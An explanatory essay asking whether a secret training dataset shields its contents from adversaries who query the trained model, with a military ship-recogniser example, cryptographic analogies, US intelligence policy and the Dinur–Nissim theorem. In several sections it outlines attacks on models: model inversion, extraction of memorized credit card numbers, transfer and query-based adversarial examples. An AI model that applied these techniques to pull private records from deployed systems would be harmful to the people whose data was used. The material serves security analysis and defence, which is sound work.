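# Does keeping a dataset secret stop adversaries from extracting information from the model trained on it?

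## What can be kept secret in an analytic system

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that recognises ships from above, a programmer collects overhead pictures of ships, labels each with the right name, such as "frigate", and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The labelled pictures are the training data, and the adjusting is called training. The finished model can then name ships in pictures that nobody has labelled.

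Many organisations train models on records that they keep secret, such as hospital files, bank transfers or satellite photographs. Once a model is deployed, people who are not allowed to see the records can send it inputs and read its outputs. One input together with its output is a query. The model's behaviour came from the records, so anyone who studies that behaviour is indirectly studying the records, and it is unclear how much the secrecy still protects them.

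Defence and intelligence agencies have known about this exposure for some time. In *Machine Learning* (2019), an issue of the US National Security Agency's research magazine The Next Wave, the editors wrote that national defence often requires the government to deploy its analytics (programs that turn data into judgements) in public, where an adversary can study them for weaknesses. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, warned that an opponent might deduce even a private model through reverse engineering or by breaking into a network. Both publications dealt mainly with risks to the model. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, treated data and models as no longer separate, so that a weakness in one compromises the other.

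### Data, algorithm, weights and outputs

Suppose a defence ministry trains a ship recogniser on two million satellite images, in which analysts have marked every vessel and its class, and ten thousand written reports about the same ports. Officers in allied navies send the model an image and get back a ship class with a confidence score, or they type a question and get back a few sentences. The components of such a system are ordinary. In the same issue of The Next Wave, Barry Chen, Nathan Mundhenk and Karl Ni described neural networks that place images, video, audio and text about the same thing close together in one mathematical space, so that an analyst could search a hard drive of unsorted material for everything related to a subject such as biplanes.

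The ministry could hide four things. The training data are the images, the labels and the reports. The algorithm is the training method and the model's design, including how many layers the model has, how errors are measured and how long training runs. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's outputs. The outputs are what the model returns when queried.

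An owner can hide some of these and release others. Some companies let anyone download a model's weights and never disclose what they trained it on. A research group may publish its method in full and keep the weights on its own servers. An owner can also restrict outputs to different degrees. The ministry could return the ship class without the confidence score, limit the number of queries, or let nobody outside one building use the model. That last choice protects the most, but it would prevent the allied captain at sea from using the model.

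This kind of sorting works well in ordinary computer security because a system's design is separate from the private data inside it. A bank can publish how its payment software works without revealing anyone's balance. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that the separation is less clear in AI because a model's training data are closely tied to its properties and performance. The four secrets may be stored separately, but the weights are produced from the data and the algorithm, and every output is produced from the weights, so some information carries over at each step.

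### Black-box and white-box access

An adversary with black-box access, like the allied officer in the example, can send queries and read outputs but cannot see the weights. An adversary with white-box access, such as a spy who copies the model file or anyone who downloads an openly released model, has the weights and the model's design.

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, because she has the model file and can run it on any input as often as she likes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against inputs crafted to fool a model, that a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. They add that black-box access varies. An attacker may have limited or unlimited queries, and may see only the winning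 class or the probability the model assigns to every class. The full probabilities, such as "frigate 71%, destroyer 26%, tanker 3%", reveal more than "frigate" alone.

Authors define "white-box" differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term only for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the training data. They call an attacker who has the weights but not the data "gray-box". For a question about secret data, the narrower meaning of "white-box" (access to the weights and design but not the data) is more useful, because an adversary who already has the data has nothing left to extract.

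### What an adversary may want

A rival navy could query the ship recogniser for several quite different reasons, and the research literature has a name for each.

| What the adversary wants | Name of the attack | In the ship example |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether a given record was in the training data | Membership inference | Whether the ministry held a certain photograph of a dry dock |
| A record from the training data | Training data extraction | A paragraph of an analyst's report |
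| A hidden attribute, or a typical example of a class | Model inversion | A picture of what the model treats as a typical missile boat |
| A fact about the training data as a whole | Property inference | Which ports the ministry watches, and at what resolution |
| The weights, or a copy that behaves like the model | Model extraction | A second recogniser that gives the same answers |

For an intelligence service, facts about the whole collection may matter more than any single picture. A rival who learns which harbours the ministry photographs, and at what resolution, knows where to hide a ship and how well to disguise it.

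The rival may instead want only to fool the model, for instance by finding a paint scheme that gets a warship classified as a freighter. A copy of the model lets the rival test paint schemes in private. In 2017, Kegelmeyer described how an adversary could duplicate a publicly deployed model and then examine the duplicate for weaknesses at leisure. Wang and Luan, who classify attacks as model-to-data or model-to-model, note that a successful copy can also be the starting point for recovering training data.

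### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published "La Cryptographie Militaire", an article on sending secure military messages by telegraph. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the six requirements he set for a cipher. The famous one is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. The key is a short piece of information, chosen by the correspondents, that determines how the system scrambles their messages. Designers who follow the principle may still keep the system secret, but they plan as if the enemy already had it.

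Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English reprint of the article, say that people often forget this requirement and how it interacts with the famous one. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, an army that kept only its keys secret can issue new ones the same night, but an army that relied on keeping the machine's design secret has to invent another machine. Petitcolas draws general advice from the two requirements together, which is that secrets should be few and easy to replace because a system can break wherever it depends on one.

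The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle its modern form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He answered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system by noting that uncertainty about it can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use has one more unknown with three possible values, which adds little when even a simple substitution of one letter for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon added that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because users should expect the enemy to discover their system eventually.

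Hiding the method can still help somewhat. Hall and colleagues grant that attacking a well-built system is harder if the attacker must first work out how it operates. They object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw remains in the system whether or not its owner conceals it. Researchers have applied the same judgement to machine learning. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the security gains from a secret design as "quite limited", and Carlini and colleagues hold that it is unreasonable to count on a defence's algorithm staying secret, even against an attacker who can only send queries.

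### Whether a dataset can serve as the key

The ministry might accept all of this, publish its training method and model design, and keep only the images and reports secret. That appears to be what Kerckhoffs asked for, with the dataset as the key.

Carlini and colleagues give two criteria for what a machine-learning system may keep secret. A secret should be easily replaceable, meaning that there is an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak. It should also be "nonextractable", meaning that an adversary who can query the system should learn nothing about the secret. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector (a list of numbers) that a defender adds to every output of a model. An attacker who knows what the original output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that output from the one the system returned. Randomness that the system generates anew for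 each query is acceptable.

A dataset is harder to replace than a key. A key is an arbitrary string, so any other string works as well, but the images are valuable because of what they show. If a rival learns that the ministry photographs a certain naval base every Tuesday, the ministry can retrain its model on other pictures, but the rival will still know the schedule and the location of the base. The ministry can partly recover by changing the schedule or launching a sharper satellite, though this is far slower and more expensive than issuing a new key. Some secrets also go stale, such as the position of a ship six years ago. Hall and colleagues recount a related case from the 2000s, when organisations including AOL and Netflix released user records that they believed to be anonymous and researchers re-identified people in them. Practice improved afterwards, but nobody could withdraw the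 data already released.

Extraction is the harder matter, and Shannon's mathematics helps to state it. He called secrecy perfect when an intercepted cryptogram E leaves the enemy's probabilities for every possible message M exactly where they were:

P(M | E) = P(M)

Perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so most ciphers don't achieve it. With a finite key, more intercepted text usually narrows the possible keys to one. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters are enough for simple substitution in English. Good modern ciphers with short keys are therefore secure because no feasible computation can recover the key, even if the intercepted text determines it in principle.

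Now put the dataset D where the message was, and the outputs Y₁, …, Yₙ of n queries where the cryptogram was. Perfect secrecy for the dataset would mean

P(D | Y₁, …, Yₙ) = P(D)

for any queries that the adversary cares to send. If this held across every dataset that the ministry could conceivably have used, pictures of cats included, the model would give the same answers whatever its owner had fed it, and the training would have been pointless. A cipher designer works to remove any usable trace of the key from the output. A model builder needs the data to show up there. Nor is there a proof to fall back on, as Vassilev and colleagues point out: the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs.

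This argument establishes less than it first seems to, however, because the outputs only have to show what the images teach about ships. Two ministries with entirely different photographs of the same classes of vessel could end up with models that agree on nearly every input, and a rival would then learn very little from the answers about which photographs either ministry held. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) builds a definition on this point, under which an owner can deny a hypothesis about the training data if some other set of records could have produced the same result. A useful model must therefore depend on its dataset as a whole, but it could depend heavily or hardly at all on any one record. Much of the disagreement about secret datasets concerns how much models depend on individual records.

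Engineers who want a secret key in a classifier use something other than the data as the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) adds a transformation controlled by a secret key, and assumes that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key. The transformation must be independent of the data so that nobody can learn it from the training set.

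A dataset is a much better secret than an algorithm in one respect, because rivals cannot reinvent it. People publish algorithms or arrive at them independently. The biplane researchers printed their network's cost function (the formula for what counts as an error) in a magazine that anyone can read, and tested parts of their method on public image collections. Queries can also reveal parts of a model's design. But even the best engineers cannot recreate a photograph of a harbour on a particular morning if only one satellite was overhead, and where such records are classified, the law restricts who may see them. A dataset is still a weaker secret than a key, because its owner cannot replace it after a leak and cannot use the model without releasing outputs that depend on it.

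### How training moves information from data into weights

Training begins with weights that are random numbers, or with the weights of an existing model. In the second case the process is fine-tuning: The Next Wave describes engineers replacing the last layer of a trained network with a new one and then adjusting all the parameters for the new task. Either way the program takes an image from the training data and computes a score for each ship class. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the analyst's label. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little in that direction. In symbols, for an image x with label y,

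w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old; x, y)

where L is the loss, ∇L collects the slopes for all the weights, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Afterwards the ministry could delete every image and the model would run as before.

The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps, and that sum does not record the individual steps. Long narrow hulls appear in thousands of warship images, so the steps they cause add up. If a cloud shadow covers a pier in only one image, the steps from other images tend to swamp its effect. That effect may survive if the image is unusual, if the collection contains copies of it, or if the model has enough weights to fit the shadow without disturbing anything else. Researchers call this retention memorization and have measured it in working models.

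Two toy models show the extremes of how much a model's weights can reveal about its training data. The first has a single weight, the average length of three ships, which is 150 metres. Lengths of 140, 150 and 160 metres would produce that average, but so would 100, 150 and 200, so the weight alone does not reveal the individual lengths. Yet a rival who already knows that two of the ships measure 140 and 150 metres can work out the third, because 3 × 150 − 140 − 150 = 160. What an adversary can extract therefore depends partly on what they already know. The second model is a curve with ten adjustable coefficients, fitted to pass through ten data points on a graph. Anyone who has the coefficients and the points' horizontal positions can calculate every vertical value exactly.

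Real models lie in between. If the ship recogniser has a billion weights of two bytes each, it occupies 2 gigabytes. Two million images of 5 megabytes each occupy 10 terabytes, five thousand times as much. The weights cannot contain the whole collection, but they have room for about 400 complete images. Ten thousand text reports of 12 kilobytes each occupy only 120 megabytes and would fit into the weights sixteen times over. The ministry can use these figures as upper limits on what the weights could retain, but not to determine how much they actually do.

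A model's accuracy on new images is not evidence that it keeps its training data secret. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) demonstrated that malicious training code can produce models that pass the usual accuracy tests but still leak a significant amount about their training data, even to someone with only black-box access. Because that code was designed to leak data, the result does not estimate how much a model leaks after honest training. The paper also proposed that a model should capture only as much about its training data as its task needs, but left open how to formalise or certify this.

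Cryptographic methods can protect the records and the weights from the people who run the computers during training. But the finished model is still a product of the records, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that people who interact with it may be able to extract information about the records.

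## The case that a secret dataset protects

People who rely on secret datasets argue that an adversary without the data is worse off than one who has it, and that whatever the adversary can learn through the model is too slight, or too hard to get, to do much damage. This argument can hold even if the model's outputs carry some trace of its records. Scientists have made it mainly about attempts to fool a model, while writers on law and policy have made it about the records themselves. The latter argue that a model does not store its records and that a closed network stops foreign adversaries from querying it at all.

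### Blind spots in the data

Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, made the argument about fooling a model in a 2018 interview for Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*: "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. If a rival navy obtained the ministry's two million satellite images, it could sort them by ship class, weather and season. It might find that nearly every picture of its missile boats shows them at sea on a clear day, and that almost none shows them moored under netting beside a fishing fleet. It could then moor its boats that way, where the model would be less likely to recognise them. It could also train its own recogniser on the same pictures and use it to test disguises.

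Without the images, the rival has to guess, and it may not find out whether a guess worked until somebody attacks the ship. Military deception depends on knowing how the other side searches for targets. In 1999, Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys because NATO was searching with infrared sensors as well as cameras.

Deborah Frincke, then the research director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), made the same distinction between what to share and what to keep secret at a conference covered by Breaking Defense. She said the NSA borrowed algorithms from outside and saw no reason to build what somebody else had already built. Sharing data was harder, because the data were "precious" and "the lifeblood". An agency that follows her practice can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle for its methods and still keep its dataset hidden.

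Sadler's argument works only if the adversary has no other way to find the blind spots, and there are at least three. First, the data may be less secret than the owner thinks. Good labelled examples are scarce, so organisations share them widely, and a ministry that fills gaps in its collection with commercial pictures exposes that part to anyone who buys the same ones. Second, the adversary may be able to send the model queries and look for errors. Third, it may be able to infer the blind spots from what it already knows. A navy, for example, knows which of its own ships have never been in the open when a satellite passed. Sadler himself spoke of working out a system's likely blind spots, so seeing the data gives an adversary a head start. Hiding the data removes that advantage but doesn't fix the blind spots.

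### The cost of attacking a hidden model

Owners can also hide the model's internals. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended this approach in December 2018 at a workshop that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) paid for. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (Casola and Ali, 2019) summarises his talk on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

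Goldstein used a toy problem to show why such inputs are so hard to eliminate. A classifier cuts a sphere of radius 1 in half, with class A on one side and class B on the other, and the attacker may move any point by up to 0.1. On an ordinary sphere, class B and the strip of class A within the attacker's reach together cover 55% of the surface, so most of class A is safe. In 100 dimensions they cover 84%, and in 1,000 dimensions more than 99%, because a random point in n dimensions typically lies only about 1/√n from the cut, which is 0.1 when n = 100. A theorem from 1951 shows that no other way of halving the sphere leaves more of class A safe. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel.

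Goldstein pointed out that real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere, and his experiments tied a model's weakness to the complexity of the images rather than the number of dimensions. He still concluded that robustness has limits that no design can overcome. Nobody had a defence they could certify, and Casola and Ali, summarising his closing points, wrote that "the best defense is still a black-box model".

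Hiding the weights makes adversarial examples harder to create. An attacker who has the weights can use calculus to find, for every pixel at once, which small change pushes the score towards the wrong class. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate each pixel's effect, and the simplest method is to change one pixel, query the model and see how the score moves. Doing this for every pixel in the 100-by-100 picture takes about 10,000 queries, which the owner can count, limit and log.

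Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop how attackers can manage with fewer queries. Some methods estimate the slopes from far fewer queries and work nearly as well as attacks that use the model's weights. Others need no queries. The attacker trains several models of her own, finds an altered picture that fools all of them, and submits it to the hidden model. The picture will often fool that model too. Terry Boult of the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, had tried one-shot attacks of this kind on commercial face-recognition systems, with mixed results. They worked better when the attacker's model had the same structure as the target, which is a reason to hide the structure.

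A secret dataset adds some protection here, because a rival without comparable pictures will train a worse substitute model. How much it adds depends on what the pictures show. Secrecy helps less with pictures of the rival navy's own ships, which that navy can photograph whenever it likes, probably from closer than any satellite.

Goldstein's remark therefore depends on the owner limiting queries and on the attacker lacking a good stand-in. It also has little bearing on secret records, because he was discussing how to fool a classifier, not how to extract what it learned. Black-box access would protect the records equally well only if attacks on them also became much harder without the weights.

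Secrecy also has a downside for the defender. Several participants complained about government research programmes that let only funded teams see their datasets. Boult argued that such programmes lose everyone else's ideas. Some of the people shut out would have found the blind spots and reported them.

### Patterns instead of records

Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), an article on US intelligence law, that a trained model contains no copies of individual records, only weights that reflect patterns across them. A database, by contrast, keeps each record separately, so a clerk can find, copy or delete it. Feldman concludes that "a properly designed model cannot reproduce specific training records on demand".

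Feldman accepts that models sometimes memorize passages, especially ones that occur often or look unusual, but calls the risk "increasingly manageable" with four safeguards. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the weights much. Output filters block answers that contain certain kinds of sensitive information. Red teams act as attackers and try to extract records before the model goes into service. Audit logs let the owner trace a disclosure afterwards. Feldman grants that none of these is perfect but argues that together they bring the risk far below what US rules seem to assume. He cites PrivacyScalpel, a 2025 technique that he says cuts leaks of personal information to 0% while keeping more than 99% of a model's usefulness.

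His account correctly describes the file on the disk. Somebody who searched the ship recogniser's weights for a sentence from an analyst's report would find only numbers. But they might still be able to recover the sentence by other means, since the curve with ten coefficients doesn't contain a list of its points either, and the points can be recovered from it. The argument therefore depends mainly on its second half, the claim that owners can manage whatever the model has memorized.

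That claim rests on conditions that a secret military dataset may not meet. Feldman's examples of filtering concern personal information, much of which has a recognisable form, such as a name or telephone number. A classified fact can look like any other sentence. "The frigate sails on Thursday" might come from a newspaper or from an agent in the port, and a filter can distinguish the two only if it has a list of the secrets. A thief who copies the weights can also run the model without filters or logs. Differential privacy would still protect the records in that case, because it is applied during training.

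### Fine-tuned models under US intelligence rules

American intelligence lawyers have had to decide whether a model counts as the data it was trained on. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, governs how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information, particularly about US citizens and residents. Each agency follows its own guidelines under the order, approved by the Attorney General. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance on applying those guidelines to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models (Intelligence Community, 2024). The guidance is meant to protect Americans' privacy, not to hide military secrets from foreign powers, but both aims raise the technical question of whether someone with access to a model can extract its training data.

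The guidance treats models that an agency acquires differently from models that it changes. An agency that acquires a commercial model generally has not "collected" the data that the vendor trained it on. That can change if the agency can access the data in their original form, including by reverse engineering the model, and has the authority and intention to do so. This part of the guidance fits Feldman's view that a model is not a pile of documents.

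If an agency fine-tunes a model on information that its guidelines cover, however, it must follow the rules for that information, including any on use, querying, retention and sharing. Rules for searching a database may then apply to every prompt an analyst types. Agencies must also consult the Department of Justice and ODNI before using anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on electronic surveillance. The Intelligence Community's lawyers did not authorise any agency to share a model fine-tuned on its own collection with another agency or an outsider, and each proposal to do so needs separate consideration. In effect, the lawyers treated the fine-tuned model as if it might still contain the records it was trained on.

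Feldman objects that these obligations make no sense for a model, using the Defense Department's guidelines as his example. The department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for five years at most. If a model has learned from a thousand documents and one of them must be deleted, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because engineers cannot reliably remove one document's influence without retraining. Under the rules on sharing, a user might need permission to see every document in the training data, even if the model never reveals any of them. An agency can limit what it shares by sending only some pages of a report, which it cannot do with a model. The rules on querying require written reasons for a search, but prompting a model is not a search.

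On a milder reading, "where applicable" lets agencies leave out rules that do not fit. Feldman doubts that cautious government lawyers would rely on that reading. He expects agencies to avoid training altogether, either by buying commercial models that they cannot inspect or by connecting a model to a document store through retrieval. He thinks the rules should depend on what a user sees, and he proposes a safe harbour with lighter duties for a model if its owner demonstrates that it does not memorize, tests it rigorously and filters personal information from its outputs.

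Feldman's deletion example also counts against him. If nobody can remove a document's influence from the weights, then the weights still contain something of the document. He could fairly reply that influence is not disclosure, since a ship's length affects a fleet's average length, yet nobody can work out the ship's length from that average. Whether a given model discloses a document or is only influenced by it has to be measured, and his safe harbour presupposes a measurement good enough to rely on. A red team that fails to extract a record has shown only that its own methods failed, and a better-funded opponent may have others.

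The drafters promised a review every six months, but Feldman found no published revision. The guidance remains on the Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page, where its title now refers to "Foundation SI Models" (SI stands for super intelligence).

### Networks that adversaries cannot reach

The argument from closed networks does not depend on how models work. A foreign intelligence service that cannot reach the ministry's network cannot query the ship recogniser. Even if the model had memorized every analyst's report word for word, the service would learn nothing from it. This is the best of the arguments for an owner who can actually keep outsiders off the network, and US practice relies heavily on it.

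The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), part of the US National Archives, sets standards for handling classified information. Its Notice 2026-01, issued on 30 March 2026, bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. A similar ban covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but below the threshold for classification. ISOO also advises agencies to involve their information, security and classification officers before deciding what a system may receive.

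ISOO's notice calls an AI system closed if its behaviour stays fixed after deployment unless its developers change it, and open if it adapts to what it receives. In 2018, Frincke described an NSA tool that improved as analysts marked its findings with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. By ISOO's definition, that tool would be open even if it had no connection to outside networks.

ISOO's notice does not settle whether the weights of a model trained on classified data take on the classification of the records, who may query the model, or how to mark its answers. Agencies have to work this out from the general rules on classified information, to which the notice refers them. One of ISOO's examples of a closed system is a pre-trained model that receives no updates, and such a model would fit the definition whether it was trained on web pages or classified records. The notice bans putting secrets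 into a system that isn't permitted to hold them, but training a model on secrets also raises the problem of what a permitted system may reveal.

The network argument holds only if the adversary has no account on the network, no agent among its users and no copy of the weights. The model's outputs must also stay on the network, or go only to people allowed to see anything the model could reveal. These conditions are already hard to meet for the ship recogniser, because the ministry built it for officers of allied navies.

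### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models were already answering questions in classified settings. Training on classified data would go further because surveillance reports and battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves", according to the passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

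The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports a US defence official's account of how the training would work. It would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. By controlling where the training happens and who is present, these precautions would keep the data from outsiders during training, but they would not restrict what the finished model outputs to its users.

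Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, saw very little danger of the data surfacing on the public internet or getting back to the company if the department sets the system up properly. He was more worried that a model shared across the whole department could reveal information to personnel who aren't cleared to see it, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

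Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI systems, described the same problem to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and let each person see only what the job requires. An analyst of Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If one model is trained on both sets of reports, the analyst could ask it for the names of the agents in China. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice of training data a catch-22, because a model trained on too little is not useful.

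Mehta's confidence about the internet depends on the network and the contract with the company, so he could be right even if the model memorized a great deal. Whether secrets leak between users with different clearances depends on the model, because those users are already on the network. If memorization is as manageable as Feldman believes, one model could serve them all. If not, the department would have to give each group its own model, or keep the secrets out of training and supply them by retrieval, as the systems that German describes do.

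Public reporting does not make clear whether training on classified records has begun. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, for prototypes that became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. OpenAI's agreement was later extended to those networks and refers to "mission-focused" models, as TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes. But the government blacked out large parts of the agreement.

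The department also changes suppliers quickly. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had already moved from Anthropic's models to others. If Anthropic's models had been trained on classified records, every retired copy would have to be guarded or destroyed.

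The number of insiders could be very large. More than a million people have signed on to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and an official told German that the department wants AI tools at all classification levels. For now, GenAI.mil users type their questions into a chat window. One official complained to Vincent that he could not build agents without an API, which lets other software send queries automatically, and that work he could do in 20 minutes at home took him four hours. The same restriction on a classified system would slow down an insider who wanted to send a model ten thousand queries. The department would lose that protection if it gave its staff the agents they are asking for.

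## The case that answering queries undoes the secrecy

A model is useful only if its answers depend on its training data, so each answer reveals something about those data. Each answer also rules out some of the datasets that the owner might have used, so an insider who can send the model ten thousand queries can combine the answers to narrow down the possibilities. Once she has ruled out enough of them, she knows roughly what the secret dataset contains without having opened it.

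The early steps follow from how training works, but the last one is harder to establish because the adversary may learn a little from every answer without ever learning enough to identify a record.

### How much an answer can carry

The length of an answer limits how much information it can carry. If the ship recogniser returns one of 20 class names, each answer carries at most log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3 (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no reply). Ten thousand such answers carry at most 5.4 kilobytes, less than half the size of one 12-kilobyte report. If the model instead returns a score for every class, rounded to the nearest percent, the maximum for ten thousand answers rises to about 170 kilobytes. With 300-character text replies, it is 3 megabytes, the size of 250 reports.

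The model should usually leak far less than these ceilings allow, because most of its output concerns ships in general rather than particular pictures. But some secrets are as small as a single bit, such as whether the ministry photographs a certain dry dock.

*Adversarial Machine Learning: Categories, Concepts, and Current Landscape* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a Sandia researcher's slides for a US Department of Energy conference, gives a military example of the same trade-off. A targeting system sorts what it sees into enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck and school bus. If it returns a score for each class, an attacker may be able to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Returning only "enemy tank" prevents that attack, but the soldier can no longer tell a 70% chance of a tank and no chance of a school bus from a 40% chance of a tank and a 20% chance of a school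 bus. Kegelmeyer advised owners to think carefully before releasing anything more than the class.

### Warnings to US officials

Nicolas Papernot, who later wrote *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, made this argument in 2017 in FCW, a magazine about government technology. He said that once adversaries can interact with a deployed model, even only through an API, agencies should assume that motivated ones are "capable of reverse-engineering the model and potentially the data it was trained on". He advised agencies to watch closely how training a model could affect privacy.

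Papernot was recommending a planning assumption, much as Shannon did when he told cipher designers to suppose that the enemy knows the system. He also qualified the claim about data with "potentially", which makes it weaker than his claim about models. Designers could accept Shannon's assumption without giving up much, because they could still build a cipher that was secure under it. An agency that assumes its training data will leak may have to give up more, by withholding a useful model or training it on less data.

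The security researcher Tudor Dumitras told FCW that inputs that fool a model are hard to craft only if the adversary cannot query the system, has no training data, does not know the design and cannot access the software. Keeping the dataset secret meets only one of these four conditions, and Dumitras thought meeting all of them might be unrealistic because many government systems use open-source libraries that anyone can read.

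In 2017 Kegelmeyer warned, without a citation, that an opponent might deduce even a privately held model. By 2023 he had extended the warning from the model to its training data, with a slide titled "Just using the model can reveal private training data". His example was a face-recognition system that gives each of ten people a score. The attacker knows a person's name but not the face. She starts with a picture that scores 0.10 for every name, alters it, and keeps the alterations that raise her target's score. In the slides that score rises to 0.30, then 0.60, then 0.85, and the picture comes to resemble the person.

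Officials heard similar warnings at two workshops that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded. At the first, in August 2017, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, said that adversaries could easily extract information from a trained model, according to the National Academies' *Learning from Noisy, Adversarial Inputs*. He was answering a question, and the published summary gives no method or success rate. He also said that companies had little economic incentive to work on the problem.

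At the December 2018 workshop where Goldstein praised the black-box model as a defence, Dawn Song said more specifically that neural networks' high capacity lets attackers extract secrets from the training data by querying the model. Her example was a language model trained on emails that contained credit card and social security numbers. According to Casola and Ali, an attacker could recover the original numbers automatically, only by querying the model. But when Song's team trained a network with differential privacy, the attacker could no longer extract the secrets.

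At the same workshop, Josyula Rao of IBM pointed out that differential privacy protects information about individuals but not facts about the whole dataset. That is a serious gap for the ministry, whose most valuable secret may be the list of ports it watches. The intelligence agencies took at least the danger to individuals seriously. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported that their research arm, IARPA, was looking in January 2019 for ways to protect information about people in training datasets.

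### Two counts that differ by one person

The mathematics behind these warnings is older than modern AI and began with statistics about people. Suppose a naval hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain condition, but refuses any question about a single patient. A researcher asks how many of the 2,000 sailors in its records have been treated for depression, and the hospital answers 137. She then asks how many sailors other than 52-year-old submarine cooks have been treated for it, and the hospital answers 136. If she knows that the fleet has exactly one 52-year-old submarine cook, she can deduce that he has been treated for depression.

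This trick is called differencing. Each count covers about 2,000 people and looks harmless, so a rule against counting small groups would not stop it. The hospital would have to notice that the two questions together isolate one man, and a cleverer researcher could spread the same subtraction over a dozen questions.

The hospital could round every count to the nearest ten instead. Both answers would then be 140, and the subtraction would give zero. But in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that errors of this kind give little protection if the attacker can ask enough questions. Rounding had long looked like a reasonable compromise because researchers rarely need exact counts.

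### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

Suppose n people each have a secret value of 1 or 0, such as treated or not treated. An attacker knows enough else about them, such as age and job, to describe any group. She asks how many members of each group have a 1, and every answer is within E of the true count. She looks for any list of ones and zeros that would give counts within E of all the answers. Dinur and Nissim proved that if she asks about every possible group, her list is wrong about at most 4E people.

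Let A be the group of people whom her list marks 1 but whose true secret is 0. Her list gives a count of |A| for this group, while the true count is 0. The answer she received about A is within E of both counts, so the counts differ by at most 2E, and A has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the group she wrongly marks 0 has at most 2E members, so her list has at most 4E errors. She doesn't need to know who is in either group, because she has asked about every group.

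An example with four sailors shows how the attack works. Ana and Ben have been treated, Cal and Dee have not, and the hospital shifts every count up or down by half a patient, so E = ½. The attacker starts with 16 possible lists.

| Group | True count | Answer | What the attacker can conclude | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sailor alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 each time | Nothing, since 0 and 1 both fit | 16 |
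| Ana and Ben | 2 | 1.5 | At least one of them has been treated | 12 |
| Cal and Dee | 0 | 0.5 | At most one of them has been treated | 9 |

She learns nothing from the answers about single sailors, but the answers about pairs let her rule out seven lists. Each of the nine remaining lists is wrong about at most 4 × ½ = 2 sailors.

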